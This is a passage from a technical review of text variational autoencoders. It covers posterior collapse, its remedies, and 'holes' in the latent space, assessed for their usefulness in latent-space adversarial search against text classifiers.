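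Another problem is that computing the metric takes a great deal of computation and scales poorly with the size of the decoder (*Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration*, 2026). Estimating the full matrix with the method of Arvanitidis and colleagues would take 45,150 divergences at every point of a 300-dimensional space. A latent search could avoid most of this computation by estimating one divergence for each candidate it decodes.

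Even a cheap and exact version would leave two difficulties. The metric measures changes in probability, which can be tiny at the moment when greedy decoding changes course. Suppose that "walking" falls from 0.40 to 0.38 while "winning" rises from 0.38 to 0.40, and the other words stay as they were. For distributions over a fixed set of options, Arvanitidis and colleagues give the distance as

$$\arccos\Big(\sum_k\sqrt{p_k\,p'_k}\Big)$$

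which is 0.023 here, on a scale where two distributions with nothing in common are 1.57 apart. At this word the decoder has barely moved, yet the man has stopped walking his dog and is winning a race.

The other difficulty is that the divergence, like the reconstruction loss, treats sentences as unrelated symbols. Moving a decoder from near-certainty about "The man is walking his dog" to near-certainty about "The man is walking his puppy" covers the same distance as moving it to near-certainty about "A man is winning a race". Syrota and colleagues point out that the result always depends on how one measures distance in the output space. They suggest that units of measurement usually make the choice easy, but sentences have no such units. One could instead pull back the distance between sentence embeddings, but the latent distances would then miss whatever the embeddings miss, including much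 of negation.

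## Training studies: when the decoder ignores the latent code

The theory so far concerns latent codes that influence the decoder's output, but in a text VAE the codes may have no influence. Training often ends in posterior collapse, where the decoder predicts each word from the words before it and ignores the code. Such a model can still generate good sentences, but changing the code does not affect them.

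### What a code costs and what it saves

The KL term of the VAE objective puts a price on information. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, use an identity that splits its average over the dataset into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

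The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information the codes carry about their sentences, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The other part measures how far the aggregated posterior $q(z)$ is from the prior. Because this part is never negative, the total penalty in nats is at least as large as the information stored in the codes.

Suppose that the decoder already gives every sentence its true probability without any help from the code. Its average reconstruction loss is then the entropy of the data, $H(x)$, and a code can lower that loss by at most the information it carries. The average value of the objective is therefore at most

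$$-\big(H(x)-I(x;z)\big)-I(x;z)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = -H(x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Using the code adds at least as much to the loss as it removes. For example, suppose half of all sentences mention a dog and the other half a bicycle. A code that records which one adds $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the loss and removes 0.69 at the word where the decoder would otherwise have to guess.

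Real decoders are imperfect, so using the latent code can still improve the training objective by supplying information they miss. An autoregressive decoder misses little, because it can predict much about the next word from the earlier words in the sentence. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes the usual hope that the code will capture the topic while the decoder handles local word choice, but the objective doesn't require this division.

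### What a search finds in a collapsed model

When the KL term is zero, the encoder gives every sentence the same distribution of codes, namely the prior. During training the decoder then receives random numbers that have nothing to do with the sentence it must write. Its best response is to use the same word probabilities at every code, because the logarithm is concave and

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]\le\log \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}\big[p(x\mid z)\big]$$

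with equality only if $p(x\mid z)$ does not vary with $z$. Greedy decoding then picks the same first word for every code, the same second word, and so on to the end. The whole latent space is a single cell that contains one sentence.

The attack success rate would not reveal the problem. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every review in a set that is half positive and half negative, and labels the decoder's one sentence positive. A search that compares this label with the original review's label would report an adversary for every negative review, at a distance of almost zero, and none for any positive review, giving a success rate of 50%.

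Trained models come close to this extreme. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reports that a VAE whose KL term had collapsed generated very similar sentences from different random codes. The clearest demonstration is in *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the ARAE's jumbled-sentence test on SNLI and measured the loss on the original sentences. A plain VAE's loss barely changed, from 33.10 after one swap to 33.12 after four, because the decoder was not using the code.

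This also weakens the ARAE's win over a plain autoencoder on that test. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the plain autoencoder's loss rose from 26.05 after one swap to 63.07 after four, so the collapsed VAE easily beat it too. A model can do well on heavily jumbled input by relying less on its code. The ARAE did use its codes, since its loss rose with every swap, but its smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean that it places similar sentences close together.

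### The first text VAE

When Bowman and colleagues applied the VAE to sentences, most of their training runs ended with a KL term of zero, which means the decoder was ignoring the latent code. They attribute this to the order in which the networks learn. Random sampling makes the code noisy, and the LSTM decoder is sensitive to noise, so it first learns whatever it can without the code. After that, almost no gradient reaches the encoder, so it can't learn to produce more useful codes.

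They combined two remedies, annealing and word dropout. Annealing multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises gradually from zero to one, so the model begins as an almost plain autoencoder and the full KL penalty applies only later. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, the KL term rose sharply early in training, fell sharply as the weight increased, and then slowly rose again. Word dropout weakens the decoder by replacing some of the earlier words it sees during training with a marker for an unknown word, so the decoder needs the latent code more.

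These are the test results on the Penn Treebank, as negative log-probability per sentence:

| Decoder | Language model without a code | VAE, total | KL part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees its earlier words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Sees none of them | 135 | 125 | 15 |

With the ordinary decoder, using the code lowered the reconstruction loss by 1 nat but added a KL term of 2 nats, so the total loss rose by 1 nat. The VAE figures are upper bounds, so the true totals may be slightly lower. The mutual information between code and sentence cannot exceed the KL term, so a 2-nat code can distinguish at most about seven equally common kinds of sentence ($e^2\approx 7.4$). A 15-nat code could distinguish about three million, but the decoder that relied on so much information produces poor text.

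Samples from a model trained on novels show the same tradeoff. Without word dropout, two random codes produced '"no," he said' and '"thank you," he said'. Hiding a quarter of the words produced a longer and more specific sentence, in which a woman puts her hand on a man's shoulder and follows him to the door. When the decoder saw no earlier words, one sample began "i i hear some of of of". Searching the latent space requires a decoder that writes English and whose output depends on the code, and word dropout strengthens that dependence but makes the English worse.

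### Why training ends there

He and colleagues blame a lagging encoder. They write the objective in another form,

$$\log p(x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

where $p(z\mid x)$ is the true posterior, the distribution of codes that the current decoder implies for a sentence. The encoder's task is to match it, but it changes with every update of the decoder. If the decoder begins to use the code while the encoder still returns the prior for every sentence, the two disagree, and the decoder can remove the disagreement by ignoring the code again.

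They observed this on 20,000 artificial sequences, using a VAE whose code was a single number. For 500 sequences, they plotted the mean of the true posterior against the encoder's mean. Both means started near zero for every sequence. The true posterior means then began to differ between sequences while the encoder's means stayed near zero. Eventually the true posterior means returned to zero.

He and colleagues therefore update the encoder until it stops improving, usually 30 to 100 times, before each decoder update, and return to normal training within about five epochs. This raised the KL term from 0.0 to 5.6 on Yahoo answers and from 0.0 to 3.4 on Yelp reviews. Training took 2.2 times as long on Yahoo and 3.7 times as long on Yelp. Since the objective did not change, ordinary VAE training had evidently reached a worse solution than it could have. However, the average negative log-probability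 improved only slightly. On Yahoo it was 328.2, compared with 329.0 for the collapsed VAE and 328.0 for a language model with no code. Adding annealing lowered it to 326.7.

The encoder lagging behind the decoder cannot explain every collapse. Li and colleagues first trained the encoder as part of a plain autoencoder, so that its codes were informative from the start, and then switched to the full VAE objective. The KL term still fell to zero immediately. A good starting point for the encoder is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, though this doesn't refute He and colleagues, whose method keeps the encoder matched to the decoder throughout training.

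Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, question whether the KL term deserves the blame at all. They study a model simple enough to solve, with a linear decoder and Gaussian noise:

$$p(x\mid z)=\mathcal{N}(Wz+\mu,\;\sigma^2 I)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction in which one coordinate of the code moves the output, so the decoder ignores a coordinate whose column is all zeros. If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is fixed, the best $W$ includes a direction only if the data's variance along it exceeds $\sigma^2$. For example, if $\sigma^2 = 1$, the best $W$ leaves out a direction with variance 0.5, because the noise term can account for that variation.

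This happens even when training maximises the exact log-probability of the data rather than a bound with a KL term. Lucas and colleagues prove that the bound adds no local maxima in the linear case. They find that the noise level also matters in deeper networks with Gaussian outputs. The proof does not carry over to text, because word probabilities have no $\sigma^2$, but it does show that removing the KL term does not always prevent collapse.

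Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, give the most general account, and the proof takes one line. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(z\mid x)\propto p(z)\,p(x\mid z)$$

so the true posterior equals the prior exactly when $p(x\mid z)$ is the same for every $z$. Statisticians call such a variable non-identifiable. In one of their examples, the data form two clusters and the code is a label with two values. One optimal fit assigns a label to each cluster. In another, which is just as good, each label can generate the entire dataset, and the label says nothing. The objective is indifferent between them, much as it was about the dog and the bicycle.

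Wang and colleagues propose a decoder that must give different probabilities at different codes, whatever its parameters. On a Yahoo dataset, this raised the KL term from 0.0 to 7.2 with almost the same fit to the data, although training requires considerably more computation. The guarantee is weaker than a latent search needs. A decoder meets it even if moving to another code only changes the probability of "walking" from 0.400 to 0.401, and greedy decoding writes the same sentence at both codes. Wang and colleagues also point out that their theorem concerns the true posterior, so a poor encoder can still collapse even with this decoder.

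### Remedies compared

The most direct remedy is to multiply the KL term by a constant $\beta$ below one throughout training. He and colleagues tried four values on Yahoo. The KL term was still 0.0 at $\beta = 0.8$, but reached 0.3 at 0.6, 6.3 at 0.4 and 19.1 at 0.2. Between 0.4 and 0.2 it tripled, while the estimated mutual information rose only from 2.8 to 3.3. Most of the increase came from a larger mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior, although the exact split is uncertain because their estimator of mutual information is biased. Such a mismatch degrades sentences generated from random codes. It should matter less to a search, which starts from the code of a real sentence and stays near it.

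Annealing reduces the KL penalty only temporarily. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) states that the KL term usually still vanishes once its weight reaches one, unless annealing is combined with word dropout or early stopping. Lucas and colleagues also found that their annealed models typically collapsed once normal training resumed. To address this, *Cyclical Annealing Schedule* (2019) proposes raising the weight from zero to one several times, which gives repeated opportunities to train the encoder and decoder to work together.

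Free bits are an allowance. The KL term in the loss becomes

$$\max\big(\lambda,\;\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big)$$

so the model has nothing to gain by going below $\lambda$ nats and may as well store something. A variant sets a separate allowance for each coordinate of the code. It keeps every coordinate in use, but this can mislead. With a target of 7 on the Penn Treebank, the variant had all 32 coordinates active and a reconstruction loss of 99.0, while a single allowance had four active coordinates and a loss of 95.6.

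Batch normalisation is another way to impose a minimum on the KL term. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) applies it to the encoder, which adds almost no computation to training. If the mean of each of the $d$ latent coordinates has a fixed variance $\gamma^2$ across a batch of sentences, then by the KL formula for Gaussians the average KL term is at least $d\gamma^2/2$. With 32 coordinates and $\gamma=0.5$, that is 4 nats. This stops the encoder from giving every sentence the same code, but the decoder still has to learn to use the differences.

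Li and colleagues compared several of these methods under the same conditions. Their own method trains a plain autoencoder, discards its decoder, and continues with free bits while the weight on the KL term rises from zero to one:

| Training method | KL term, Penn Treebank | Reconstruction loss, Penn Treebank | Reconstruction BLEU, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | – | 70.4 | 60.8 |
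| VAE | 0.00 | 101.3 | 1.8 |
| VAE with annealing | 0.00 | 101.3 | 2.5 |
| VAE with cyclical annealing | 1.37 | 101.9 | 4.4 |
| VAE with extra encoder updates | 0.93 | 100.3 | 3.0 |
| VAE with one allowance of 7 nats | 7.05 | 95.6 | 8.1 |
| VAE with pretraining and free bits, target 4 | 4.99 | 96.9 | 8.6 |

The combined method also had the lowest perplexity on the Penn Treebank, 96.2 against 100.5 for an ordinary language model, which makes it a success by the field's usual standards. But it is close to useless for latent search. Its reconstruction BLEU of 8.6 means that the decoded sentence shares very little wording with the input, so an attack would start from a different sentence. Someone choosing a VAE for latent search should therefore check its reconstructions first, because a healthy KL term or a good perplexity does not show that the model reconstructs its input well.

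### Codes that remember how a sentence begins

Even a few nats could be useful if they held the right information. To find out what the code stores, Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, compared VAEs trained with free bits to an LSTM language model of the same size, measuring the loss at each position in 15-word sentences from Yahoo. Wherever the VAE has the lower loss, the improvement must come from the code.

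The code helped the decoder much more at the beginning and end of the sentence than in the middle. With an allowance of 8 nats, the loss was about 50% lower on the first few words and near the end, where the decoder has to predict when to stop. Three other datasets showed similar peaks. Bosc and Vincent also built VAEs whose code was the correct topic or sentiment label. The ordinary VAEs recovered the first word of the input two to five times as often as these did, so their codes must have recorded more about the opening than the label implies.

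In the training objective, a nat saved on the first word counts as much as a nat saved on the word that decides the sentiment. The first word is easy to save on because the decoder has no earlier words to predict it from. Bosc and Vincent observe that an encoder could fill all the information capacity it is allowed by copying the opening words. Raising the limit would let it copy more of them, but they cite several studies in which storing more information made the model fit the data less well.

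This restricts what a latent search can do. Suppose the code of "The man is walking his dog" records little more than "The man is" and a length of six words. The decoder will complete the sentence with something common, so the output may not mention a dog even before the search changes the code. Moving the code might then change "The man" to "Two women" or add a few words, and the rest of the sentence will follow from the new opening. Such a search can produce fluent sentences with different labels, but it has little control over the verb or the object, which often determine an entailment label, or over an opinion in the middle of a review.

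A short distance between two codes would also be weak evidence that the texts have similar meanings. Two reviews of the same length that begin "I went here last week" could have almost the same code, even if one praises the food and the other complains about it.

Bosc and Vincent tried encoders that ignore word order, decoders that use one word distribution for every position, and frozen encoders taken from a pretrained language model. Codes from these variants predicted topic and sentiment better but stored the first word and the length less exactly, so the reconstructions were more varied. This is useful for generating many texts on one topic, but an attacker who wants to keep the details of a particular text would still have to get them from somewhere other than the code.

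### Reconstruction against generation

Latent search needs a decoder that can reproduce the original sentence, or nearly so, from its unchanged code and write natural sentences from nearby codes. Shen and colleagues measured how well text autoencoders can do both at once. Using Yelp sentences of fewer than 16 words, they plotted reconstruction BLEU against the forward perplexity of sentences decoded from random codes.

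The standard VAE reconstructed poorly, with a BLEU score near zero, and adding word dropout to the decoder raised this to at most 12.8. The plain adversarial autoencoder reconstructed almost perfectly but wrote poor sentences from random codes. Lowering $\beta$ gradually improved the VAE's reconstruction but worsened the sentences it wrote from random codes. Adding noise to the adversarial autoencoder's codes had the opposite effect, following a similar trade-off curve. Shen and colleagues chose $\beta=0.15$ for their later tests, far below the value of one that makes the objective a true bound.

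The ARAE was no better than the models on this curve. The denoising version of the adversarial autoencoder, for which Shen and colleagues proved their theorems, produced more fluent samples than any of them at the same level of reconstruction.

The test with random codes is stricter than necessary, because a latent search needs good sentences only near the codes of real ones. A model that writes nonsense from random codes may still produce good sentences there. The reconstruction test is directly relevant, and it rules out the standard VAE. For example, Bowman and colleagues' VAE encoded "we looked out at the setting sun" and decoded the mean of the resulting distribution as "they were laughing at the same time". It returned "i went to the kitchen" unchanged, but they note that accuracy fell as sentences grew longer.

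### Why the ARAE fails differently

The identity at the start of this section explains why adversarial autoencoders reconstruct so much better than the VAE. Their training objective penalizes only a mismatch between distributions of codes, while the VAE's also penalizes the mutual information. An adversarial autoencoder can therefore store as much about each sentence as the code can hold, provided that the codes as a group have the right distribution.

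Their characteristic failure is mode collapse, the repetition that Zhao, Kim and colleagues found under a fixed Gaussian prior. In random samples it looks like posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores every code, including those of real sentences. After mode collapse, however, the decoder may still reconstruct real sentences well, and the problem is in the codes that the prior supplies.

A search that moves the encoder's code directly could therefore still work after mode collapse, at least for small moves. The 2018 search sends every code through the generator, so if the generator produces only a few kinds of code, the search can reach only a few kinds of sentence, however good the encoder and decoder are. This is a practical reason to learn the prior.

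A fixed Gaussian does not always cause mode collapse, though. Shen and colleagues used one for their adversarial autoencoders and describe training as very stable. Their data and adversarial loss were different, although they also tried the Wasserstein version and saw no gain. The collapse probably depends more on training details than on the Gaussian itself.

### Text VAEs since 2025

Larger language models make better decoders, which are more likely to ignore the latent code. Researchers still treat this collapse as an unsolved problem. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) attributes it to the dominance of the autoregressive decoder and removes autoregression from the decoder entirely. The decoder produces all the tokens in parallel, and the order of the sentence has to come from a sequence of latent variables. The decoder can no longer rely on earlier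 tokens instead of the code, but a search no longer has a single vector for the whole sentence to move.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) trains a language model to predict vectors that an autoencoder can turn back into text. A plain autoencoder reconstructed its input almost perfectly, but a language model could hardly learn to predict its vectors. Adding a weighted KL term made the latent space smoother, but some coordinates of the code then collapsed to the prior. The final version needs further measures to prevent this collapse, as well as dropout during autoencoder training.

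VAEs that join a pretrained encoder to a pretrained decoder, such as the OPTIMUS model behind S2B2-Attack, mostly keep the standard Gaussian prior. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the Gaussian being easy to handle mathematically and to optimise. It describes generating text from only the code and a start marker, reasoning that the code contains all the essential information. How much information the code actually holds depends on training, and fluent output can't settle the question because a strong decoder can write fluent sentences with or without using the code.

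Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, call the existing compromise between reconstruction and regularisation unsatisfactory. To counter collapse, they add a loss that encourages different codes to give different outputs without restricting the decoder's design. They tested it on images, where the decoder has no earlier words to predict from. *λ-VAE* (2026) offers another formal account of collapse and a remedy that equalises variances.

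Some recent text autoencoders avoid this problem because they are not VAEs. SONAR, which supplies the codes for SPARTA, and the Qwen-based autoencoder of Pathak, Jain and Berg both train the decoder to recover text from a code without penalizing each sentence's divergence from a prior. The Qwen model's codes are easily large enough to hold every word of the input, and the model tolerates random noise, which suggests that accurate reconstruction need not make a code fragile.

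## Mapping studies: discontinuities, or holes, in the latent space

A decoder that relies on its latent code can still handle some codes badly. Researchers call these places in the latent space holes, but they use the word for two different things, each of which causes a different problem for latent search.

### Two definitions of a hole

Some regions of the latent space receive few or no codes from real sentences, so training hardly constrains the decoder's output there. By one definition, a hole is a region where the aggregated posterior, the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, has low density. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes holes as regions where the aggregated posterior has low density but the prior has high density, which matters when generating text from random codes. *Cosmos* (2025) describes a text autoencoder in which broad regions of the latent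 space correspond to no text.

The other definition ignores density and looks at the output. Take closely spaced codes $z_1, z_2, \dots$ along a path, decode them into $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and compare each change in the output with the change in the code:

$$R_i=\frac{D_{\mathrm{output}}(x_i,x_{i+1})}{D_{\mathrm{latent}}(z_i,z_{i+1})}$$

A hole is then a place where this ratio is unusually large. If the output distance is related to meaning, the ratio measures how much a small latent step can change the meaning.

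*Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding* (2018) uses such a ratio to look for jumps in an encoder. It counts a path as discontinuous only if the largest ratio is more than ten times the 90th percentile. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) reports the largest ratio divided by the 90th percentile, which shows how close a path comes to the tenfold limit.

A region can be a hole by one definition and not by the other. A decoder may produce sensible, gradually changing text in an empty region, and its output can change abruptly in a crowded one, because every text decoder divides the space into cells and the text changes at their borders.

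### Moving a sentiment coordinate

Xu, Cheung and Cao (2020), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, studied low-density holes. They trained a VAE with 80-number codes on Yelp restaurant reviews, using a KL weight of 0.35 and extra encoder updates to prevent posterior collapse. One of the 80 coordinates predicted a review's sentiment with about 75% accuracy, while the others did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues tried to reverse the sentiment by changing that coordinate alone:

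| Change to the code | Outputs with the intended sentiment | BLEU against the original |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 26.8% | 27.9 |
| Two standard deviations | 57.5% | 11.7 |
| To the most extreme value in training | 88.1% | 4.6 |

One original review complained that "the pizza is offered without toppings" and lacked flavour. The smallest change produced a complaint about "pittsburgh sauce". The largest produced "the service is a great cut and the food is top notch in charlotte", which has the intended sentiment but doesn't mention pizza. The other 79 coordinates had not changed, so the decoder was no longer properly using the information they stored.

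To test whether the moved codes had landed in holes, Xu and colleagues estimated the aggregated posterior as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each of the $N$ training sentences, and computed the negative log-likelihood of each code:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=-\log\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}q(z\mid x_n)$$

For 1,000 test sentences, this value rose after the change, and larger changes raised it more. The new codes therefore lay in regions of lower density, but this doesn't show that there are gaps between the codes. A standard Gaussian has no gaps, yet moving one coordinate from 0 to 4 raises the negative log-likelihood by $4^2/2=8$, which divides the density by about 3,000. A longer move would probably also change more of the text whatever the density, so the experiment can't separate the effect of density from that of distance.

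Xu and colleagues looked for gaps more directly with the mapper algorithm, which summarises the shape of a cloud of points as a graph. It sorts the points into overlapping slices, here by the sum of their coordinates, groups nearby points within each slice, and links groups that share a point. They used 100,000 codes per model and 16 coordinates of each code. They found one connected region for a VAE trained on images of handwritten characters and many separate regions for the one trained on text. The difference persisted when they varied the number of slices.

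This result depends on the radius used to group points, and Xu and colleagues report only one, 0.1. Two random draws from a 16-dimensional standard Gaussian are typically about 5.7 apart, and with 100,000 draws almost none would have a neighbour within 0.1. The algorithm could therefore fail to connect points from a distribution without gaps if they were spread widely enough. The contrast between images and text would be more convincing if Xu and colleagues had scaled the radius to the spread of each model's codes.

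### Keeping the codes inside a triangle

To avoid low-density regions, Xu and colleagues restricted where the codes could go. Their constrained model divides each code into a part with 16 numbers, which is meant to hold the sentiment, and a part with 64 numbers for everything else. The mean of the first part is a weighted average of $K$ learned vectors:

$$\mu=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i e_i,\qquad p_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i=1$$

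The possible means form a simplex, which is a triangle for the three vectors they used on Yelp. One extra loss keeps the vectors perpendicular and equally long. Another encourages different sentences to have different weights, so that their codes fill the triangle. A user changes the sentiment by setting the first part of the code to one of the corners.

With this model, 60.2% of the outputs had the intended sentiment and the BLEU score was 33.7. Both results were better than those from a change of two standard deviations in the ordinary VAE. The negative log-likelihood hardly changed after the move, and the mapper algorithm found one connected region. The complaint about the pizza became "the pizza is full of spicy and it's delicious".

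Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that holes caused the earlier failures. However, the constrained model also has a separate encoder for the first part of the code. When they removed the loss that fills the triangle, codes covered the triangle poorly, so its corners were more likely to lie in empty regions. The decoder then kept more of the original wording, with a BLEU score of 49.3, rather than writing unrelated text, and it produced the intended sentiment only 12.3% of the time. Low density can therefore make a decoder's output change too little when the code changes, as well as too much.

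The remedy also leaves holes if holes are defined relative to the prior. With the Yelp settings, each corner is 10 units from the origin, whereas a random draw from the 16-dimensional prior is typically about 4 units away. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model's codes can never match a Gaussian prior.

### Searching for abrupt changes

Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, looked for holes by the second definition. They measured changes in the code by Euclidean distance and changes in the decoder's output by a Wasserstein distance. Because nobody can check every point in a 32-dimensional space, they devised a tree search:

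1. Encode the training sentences and reduce their codes to eight principal components, the directions in which the codes vary most.
2. Draw a box around eight encoded sentences and choose a random point inside it.
3. From that point, follow a line in each of the eight directions. Take steps of one hundredth of the smallest standard deviation that the encoder assigns to any training sentence. Convert each point back to a full code, decode it and compute the ratio.
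4. Mark the codes with outlying ratios as holes, draw new lines through them, and continue until there are more than 200.

They trained five VAEs on each of four datasets (Yelp reviews, Yahoo answers, SNLI sentences and Wikipedia sentences) and ran this search 50 times on each of the 20 combinations, finding 10,000 holes per combination. This number doesn't measure how common holes are, because each run continued until it had found a set number of them.

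For the basic VAE trained on Wikipedia, a three-component version of the search needed only about 85 lines, in a box about 0.1 wide within a latent space more than 5 wide. Li and colleagues conclude that holes are densely distributed throughout the space, including right beside the codes of real sentences.

How much this means depends on the outlier rule. Li and colleagues marked a ratio as an outlier if it exceeded

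$$Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the lower and upper quartiles. The rule marks about 0.35% of the values in a normal distribution, but ratios of distances can't be negative and are probably skewed. In an exponential distribution, which is skewed but has no jump or separate group of extreme values, it marks 4.8%. The test from 2018, with its limit of ten times the 90th percentile, would mark about one value in ten billion from the same distribution. Some of the 10,000 holes may therefore be ordinary points from the upper end of a smooth range.

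The rule is also relative, so it can mark points as holes even when the decoder barely responds to its code. This may have happened with the basic VAE. In *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained a basic VAE on Yahoo answers, also with 32-number codes and ten epochs of annealing, and its KL term collapsed to 0.0. If the same happened to Li and colleagues' basic VAE, their search on Yahoo found holes fastest in a model whose codes had no effect on its output.

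Li and colleagues also found that models with denser holes wrote less fluent text, measured by a GPT language model's perplexity on sentences decoded from the holes. The rank correlation between perplexity and the number of lines searched, where fewer lines mean denser holes, was −0.70 or stronger on every dataset. But each correlation uses only five models, and five unrelated pairs would reach −0.70 by chance about 12% of the time. The weakest result was on SNLI, where the VAE with cyclical annealing had the densest holes but wrote more fluent text than the basic VAE. On Yelp and Wikipedia the two rankings matched perfectly, which is unlikely to be chance. Even a perfect match doesn't show that holes cause less fluent text, because a model that is worse overall could have both problems.

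### Are holes vacant?

Xu and colleagues describe holes as vacant regions. Li and colleagues dispute this. They compared sentences from three kinds of code: holes, the normal codes one step away from them, and codes with the same coordinates as the holes but decoded by an untrained network. These are the average perplexities for four of the 20 combinations:

| Model and dataset | Holes | Normal codes | Untrained decoder |
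|---|---|---|---|
| Basic VAE, SNLI | 1,569 | 1,529 | 41,247 |
| Basic VAE, Wikipedia | 2,443 | 2,357 | 5,377 |
| VAE with batch normalisation, Yelp | 348 | 303 | 18,234 |
| VAE with non-Gaussian codes, Yelp | 298 | 294 | 18,211 |

Text decoded from holes was less fluent than text decoded from normal codes in all 20 combinations, significantly so in 18, but its perplexity was only 1% to 15% higher. The untrained decoder produced strings of random words. Li and colleagues conclude that holes are not vacant, because the codes in them capture some information from the training texts.

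The untrained decoder is a poor control for that conclusion. A trained autoregressive decoder can generate passable English without using its code, as posterior collapse shows. Outperforming an untrained network therefore shows that the decoder has learned some English, which it could have done even if the region were empty. A better control would run the trained decoder on codes from far outside the data, or on codes that belong to other sentences.

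The two groups also probably searched different regions. Xu and colleagues moved codes away from the data, while Li and colleagues searched small boxes around encoded sentences, where the density may well be high. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) worked with two other researchers on a separate study, *On the Low-density Latent Regions of VAE-based Language Models*, which looked for low-density holes and concluded that large ones may not exist. Abrupt changes can occur near real codes whether or not there are empty regions further away.

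Li, Peng and Lin offer a proof that their ratio detects every hole that a density measure would, but the proof has two faults. It applies the triangle inequality to squared distance, which does not satisfy it. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only $1+1=2$. It also averages the negative log-likelihood over the training sentences, whereas Xu and colleagues average the densities first and then take the logarithm.

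The order of averaging and taking the logarithm affects which points look like holes. Suppose that two sentences have Gaussian codes with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −5 and 5 on a line. At 0, in the empty middle, both methods give a negative log-likelihood of 13.4. At 5, the centre of one sentence's codes, the method of Xu and colleagues gives 1.6. Averaging the two sentences' negative log-likelihoods instead gives 25.9, so the hole appears more likely than the centre of a sentence's codes.

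The example sentences are the most worrying result for latent search. A hole in one SNLI model decoded to "the bridge was an old gentleman", while the normal code next to it decoded to "a married couple is resting". Both sentences are short and mostly grammatical, so one would expect only a small gap in perplexity, but Li and colleagues describe such neighbours as completely unrelated in meaning. If decoding was greedy, these examples show that a tiny step in the latent space can change the meaning entirely, but if the decoder sampled words, two decodings of the same code could differ as much.

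### Fighting holes and collapse together

Zhang, Bai and colleagues define a hole as a mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. They measure it at each code by the density gap:

$$\mathrm{DG}(z)=\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

A collapsed VAE has no holes in this sense, because its aggregated posterior matches the prior perfectly. Zhang and colleagues found that holes appeared when they applied the usual remedies for collapse. Their method penalises only the part of the average KL term that measures the mismatch between the aggregated posterior and the prior. This part equals the average density gap over the model's own codes. The method does not penalise the other part, the mutual information.

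Computing $q(z)$ over the whole dataset at every training step would take too long, so they use the sentences in the current batch. The method then rewards the model only for telling these sentences apart, which takes at most $\log 32\approx 3.5$ nats for a batch of 32. To store more, they apply the penalty to each coordinate of the code separately. These are some of their results on Yahoo answers:

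| Model | KL term | Mutual information | Coordinates in use | Coordinates that match the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic VAE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| KL weight of 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 3 | 31 |
| KL weight of 0.1 | 83.7 | 9.2 | 32 | 0 |
| Free bits, target 49 | 50.0 | 9.2 | 32 | 0 |
| Density-gap method | 70.8 | 9.1 | 32 | 32 |

Only the density-gap method kept every coordinate in use and matched to the prior while storing this much information. The maximum value for 10,000 test sentences is 9.2, since $\log 10{,}000\approx 9.2$. But the test answers had a lower log-likelihood under codes from the prior, at −358.0 compared with −330.7 for the basic VAE.

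Matching each coordinate to the prior separately does not remove all holes. Suppose two coordinates each follow a standard Gaussian but always have the same value. Both match the prior, but all the codes lie on one diagonal line and the rest of the plane is empty. Something like this seems to have happened to the density-gap model in the table, where subtracting its mutual information of 9.1 from its KL term of 70.8 leaves a mismatch of 61.7 nats over all coordinates together. The same subtraction gives a smaller mismatch, 40.8 nats, for free bits, which matched the prior on no coordinate. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because 10,000 narrow distributions can't fill a 32-dimensional space.

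Later work often changes the prior instead. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) trains a VAE first and then fits a more flexible prior to its codes. This reduced a measure of the mismatch from 0.353 to 0.245. The new prior improves generation from random codes, but it does little for a latent search that starts from the code of a real sentence, because the decoder stays the same.

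### Random noise and chosen directions

Several recent text models tolerate random noise well, although such noise should often disrupt a decoder if holes are as common as Li and colleagues report. The VAE in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reconstructs text almost perfectly at low noise and gets worse gradually as the noise increases. The decoder in *DiLaDiff* (2026) is very robust to noise with a standard deviation below 0.8, but above that level the share of tokens it recovers drops steeply.

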